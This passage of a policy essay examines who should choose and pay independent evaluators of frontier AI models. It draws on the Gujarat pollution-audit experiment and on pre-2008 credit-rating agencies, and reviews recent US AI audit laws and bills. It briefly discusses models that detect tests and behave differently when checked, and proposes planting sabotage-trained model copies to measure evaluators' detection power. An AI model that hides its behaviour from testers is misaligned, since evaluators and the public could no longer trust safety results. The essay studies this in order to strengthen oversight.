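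Some of this secrecy can also end once the developer has fixed the problem. Under the EU Code, a developer may already delay or block publication of certain findings by outside evaluators who test a model after its release, but for no more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. A longer period is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would seriously increase the risk. A similar limit for statements about a test's limitations would make it harder for a company to use security as an excuse to withhold them indefinitely.

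## Who chooses and pays the evaluator: the Gujarat audit experiment and its lessons

A law can make an evaluator state what its test could not show, but an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to soften the statement. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists arranged for pollution auditors to be chosen and paid by someone other than the factory they audited. These auditors falsely reported compliance about 80% less often than auditors under the usual arrangement. The main American laws and bills on AI audits leave both choosing and paying the auditor to the developer.

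### How Gujarat's factories bought clean reports

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year. Auditors visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

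In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a market that rewarded cheap, favourable reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

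Working with the regulator, the economists ran a two-year trial from 2009 at all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the economists also tied the fee to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

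| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit in the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reporting but did not end it. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the economists had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore came from a change in how the same firms behaved rather than from attracting more honest ones.

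Plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre; the legal limit is 30. The size of the fall is uncertain because the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

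Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is probably because honest reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They cannot say which change mattered most, because they introduced the changes together and the changes reinforce one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately. Pay for accuracy probably had an effect of its own, since reported pollution rose sharply when it began.

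The regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees for its whole scheme in January 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the trial, the regulator had not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed. Without re-checks, the state cannot easily tell whether its auditors have stayed honest.

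### Which parts carry over to AI

Choosing auditors at random works best when many of them can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all certified to take the same standard readings. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. SecureBio's biology specialists could not easily take over METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems, so assignments of more than a year would make sense, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work such as financial auditing.

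Paying evaluators from a central fund would help those that depend on developers' contracts. It would do little for METR, which takes no fee, unless developers had to admit whichever evaluator the fund assigned. Even a requirement may not be enough, since about three in ten eligible plants in Gujarat filed no audit in a typical year of the trial, although the state could close them for it.

The re-checks are the hardest part of the experiment to copy in AI safety testing. The engineering colleges could measure the same chimney again and compare their figure with the auditor's. If an evaluator reports that a test cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, nobody has the true answer to check the report against. A second team can only judge whether the evaluator described the test's limits correctly.

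Some of those limits are easy to check. The second team could read a sample of the runs and count how often the model mentioned a test, or how many of the scenarios were really different. It could also judge whether the evidence supports a rule-out without seeing the first team's verdict. But two teams with the same training may miss the same problems.

Detection power is harder to check, but a re-checker could plant a fault and so know the right answer in advance. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires an agent secretly changes something to see whether the agent reports it. For AI, a government institute could train some copies of a model to sabotage one kind of task and mix them with ordinary copies. Suppose an evaluator claims 90% power but finds the fault in only five of ten altered copies. If the claim were true, the evaluator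 would find five or fewer about once in 600 attempts.

A fund could even pay evaluators for stating their power honestly. Suppose the evaluator gives a probability *s* that it will catch a planted fault. The fund then deducts

$100,000 × (1 − *s*)² if the evaluator catches it, and $100,000 × *s*² if it does not.

An evaluator whose test has a real power of 50% loses $41,000 on average if it claims 90%, and $25,000 if it admits to 50%. If it improves the test to a real power of 90% and reports that figure, it loses only $9,000. The formula therefore rewards both honest reporting and better tests. Its obvious weakness is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

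Unannounced visits have no good equivalent in AI testing either. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, but they did not know when the re-checkers would arrive. A model that can detect tests may also detect the re-check and behave as it did in the original test.

Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, whereas the AI cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved omissions and vague caveats, which are harder to prove and which the trial did not study. The plants cut their pollution because the regulator acted on bad readings. An honest "we cannot tell" about an AI model usually has no such consequence, so changing who pays the evaluator might make reports franker without making developers more careful.

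### The credit-rating agencies before 2008

Official recognition does not protect an auditor from pressure if the client can go elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid government-certified credit-rating agencies to rate their safety. The policy analyst Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's staff thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. Strict agencies lost business at once, while lenient ones were penalized only years later and never heavily enough to threaten them.

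Shopping around makes a small amount of leniency matter much more. Suppose each agency has a hypothetical 30% chance of approving a doubtful security. A bank that can ask only one agency gets approval 30% of the time, but this rises to 66% if it can ask three in turn and 83% if it can ask five. The investor sees the same AAA rating either way and does not learn how many agencies refused.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. Griffin and Tang found that, within one rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business of issuing ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid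 agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment, but both are consistent with what happened in Gujarat.

Investors eventually found out which ratings were wrong, because borrowers stopped paying. People might never find out that a test of an AI model was weak, so AI evaluators could get away with leniency for longer than the rating agencies did.

### Four ways to change who pays

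A pooled fund is closest to the Gujarat design. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the audit fees of large listed firms. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. But the plan is voluntary, so a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying, and the first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body.

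Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would make payment compulsory by law. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan of the tests and the access they needed. A committee would choose among them, based partly on the quality of their past work, and the developer could object only to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would pay evaluators for completing the plan, whatever the result, and keep a reserve for repeating doubtful tests.

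Their plan would count a "well-supported finding of insufficient evidence" as a valid outcome, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. An evaluator would then lose nothing by reporting that it could not tell. But most of the bodies the plan needs don't exist yet, and a committee is easier to lobby than a lottery. Two of the four authors also work at Humane Intelligence, which might compete for the fund's contracts.

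Licensed verification organisations are the most popular idea among American legislators. The government sets safety standards and licenses private bodies to check developers against them, and these bodies compete for clients. Supporters expect competition to improve the tests, but Scholl expects it to make verifiers do the minimum that the licence allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible. He adds that in the version promoted by the non-profit Fathom, the only serious penalty a verifier can impose would cut off its own revenue.

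Scholl also argues that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for them but destroy the competition that is supposed to drive improvement. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial solution. Auditors there could not compete for plants, but in the second year their fees depended on how they ranked on accuracy, so they competed on that instead. AI verifiers could do the same if someone could measure their accuracy, but there is no known true value to compare their results with.

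AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk pays for the mistake. In the first section's example, a clean result leaves an 8.2% chance that the model is dangerous if the test had 20% power, and a 1.1% chance if it had 90%. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss that the insurer must cover. The insurer's expected payout is $820,000 after the weak test and $110,000 after the strong one. Premiums that reflected this difference would give the developer a financial reason to test better and to prove that it had.

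Insurance works less well for the largest harms. If a disaster cost $100 billion and the policy covered $1 billion, the premium would reflect only a hundredth of the damage. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks may be global, unlike the car industry's more local risks, and that insurance would need the support of strong liability laws. A careless insurer could also collect premiums for years before a rare disaster, much as the rating agencies collected fees.

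Government evaluators don't need contracts with developers, though developers could still bear the cost. American drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, but the agency decides whether to approve the drug. A testing institute with the same legal power could demand access and stop a release over an inconclusive result. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps can weaken a government body. Salary caps matter a great deal when the institute competes with developers for the same small pool of recruits. A government that wants its country's companies to win the AI race may also pressure its own testers.

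### What the law says about choice and payment

None of the four main American measures takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

| Measure | Status | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law; using an auditor is voluntary | Developer | Developer, at market rates |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law; yearly audits compulsory from 2028 | Developer | Developer |
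| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Developer | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer |

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. A state agency has until 2028 to set the criteria for licensing verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations take money from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, but those that do can cite the audit in a lawsuit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer therefore has a reason to pay for an audit only if it expects a favourable result, not if the audit might be inconclusive.

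Illinois went further in July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the findings. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, put the maximum penalty for skipping the audit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

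The ban on conditional fees protects the auditor's payment this year, but the developer can still decline to renew the contract. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and has an 80% chance of renewal each time. By the earlier formula for repeat work, it can expect four more contracts. If a blunt report lowers the chance to 50%, it can expect only one more, so the report costs it $6 million in expected fees even though the developer has obeyed the law. A fixed term of several years would reduce that cost.

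The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, not whether the model is safe. A developer could set itself weak tests, carry them out faithfully and pass. But the act, like California's SB 53, forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could object if a developer said it had ruled out a risk and its tests did not support that. The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so AI auditors may come to issue disclaimers as financial auditors do, at least on questions of compliance.

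The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 will produce auditors sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The auditors are to assess whether each company's controls and monitoring work, and report to a committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company can therefore choose both the auditor and the method, and a deadline a few weeks away favours firms it already knows.

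The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed organisation. AI Frontiers points out that under such schemes the developer would typically select and pay the assessor. An earlier discussion draft would have protected assessors from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, so an assessor that carelessly overstated what a weak test showed would have faced little legal risk. The sponsor has since revised the bill, which had not become law by early December.

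Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Kalkar and colleagues say would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. An inconclusive result could not meet that condition, whoever paid for the test.

### Evaluators who take no fee

Evaluators such as METR depend on donors as well as access. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the work ahead. Donors can also have views about which risks deserve attention, and an evaluator that relies on a few donors may choose its tests to match those views.

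Critics also allege that evaluators and developers are too close in outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who say the two groups share social circles and have similar ideas about AI risk. The researchers call this "cultural or social entanglement" and warn of a "monoculture". The overlap is plausible in a small field, but its effect on candour is unclear. Evaluators who share developers' assumptions may overlook the same weaknesses in a test, but those who fear catastrophe may be quicker to say that a clean result proves little, as METR and Apollo Research have both said about their own work.

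Drawing evaluators by lot would not help if they all had the same background. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of their fund for training and new entrants, and having evaluators take proficiency tests in which they do not know which cases are real. Such tests could show whether evaluators with different backgrounds miss different faults. If they do, a fund would get more from having two of them test the same model than from paying either one to test it twice.
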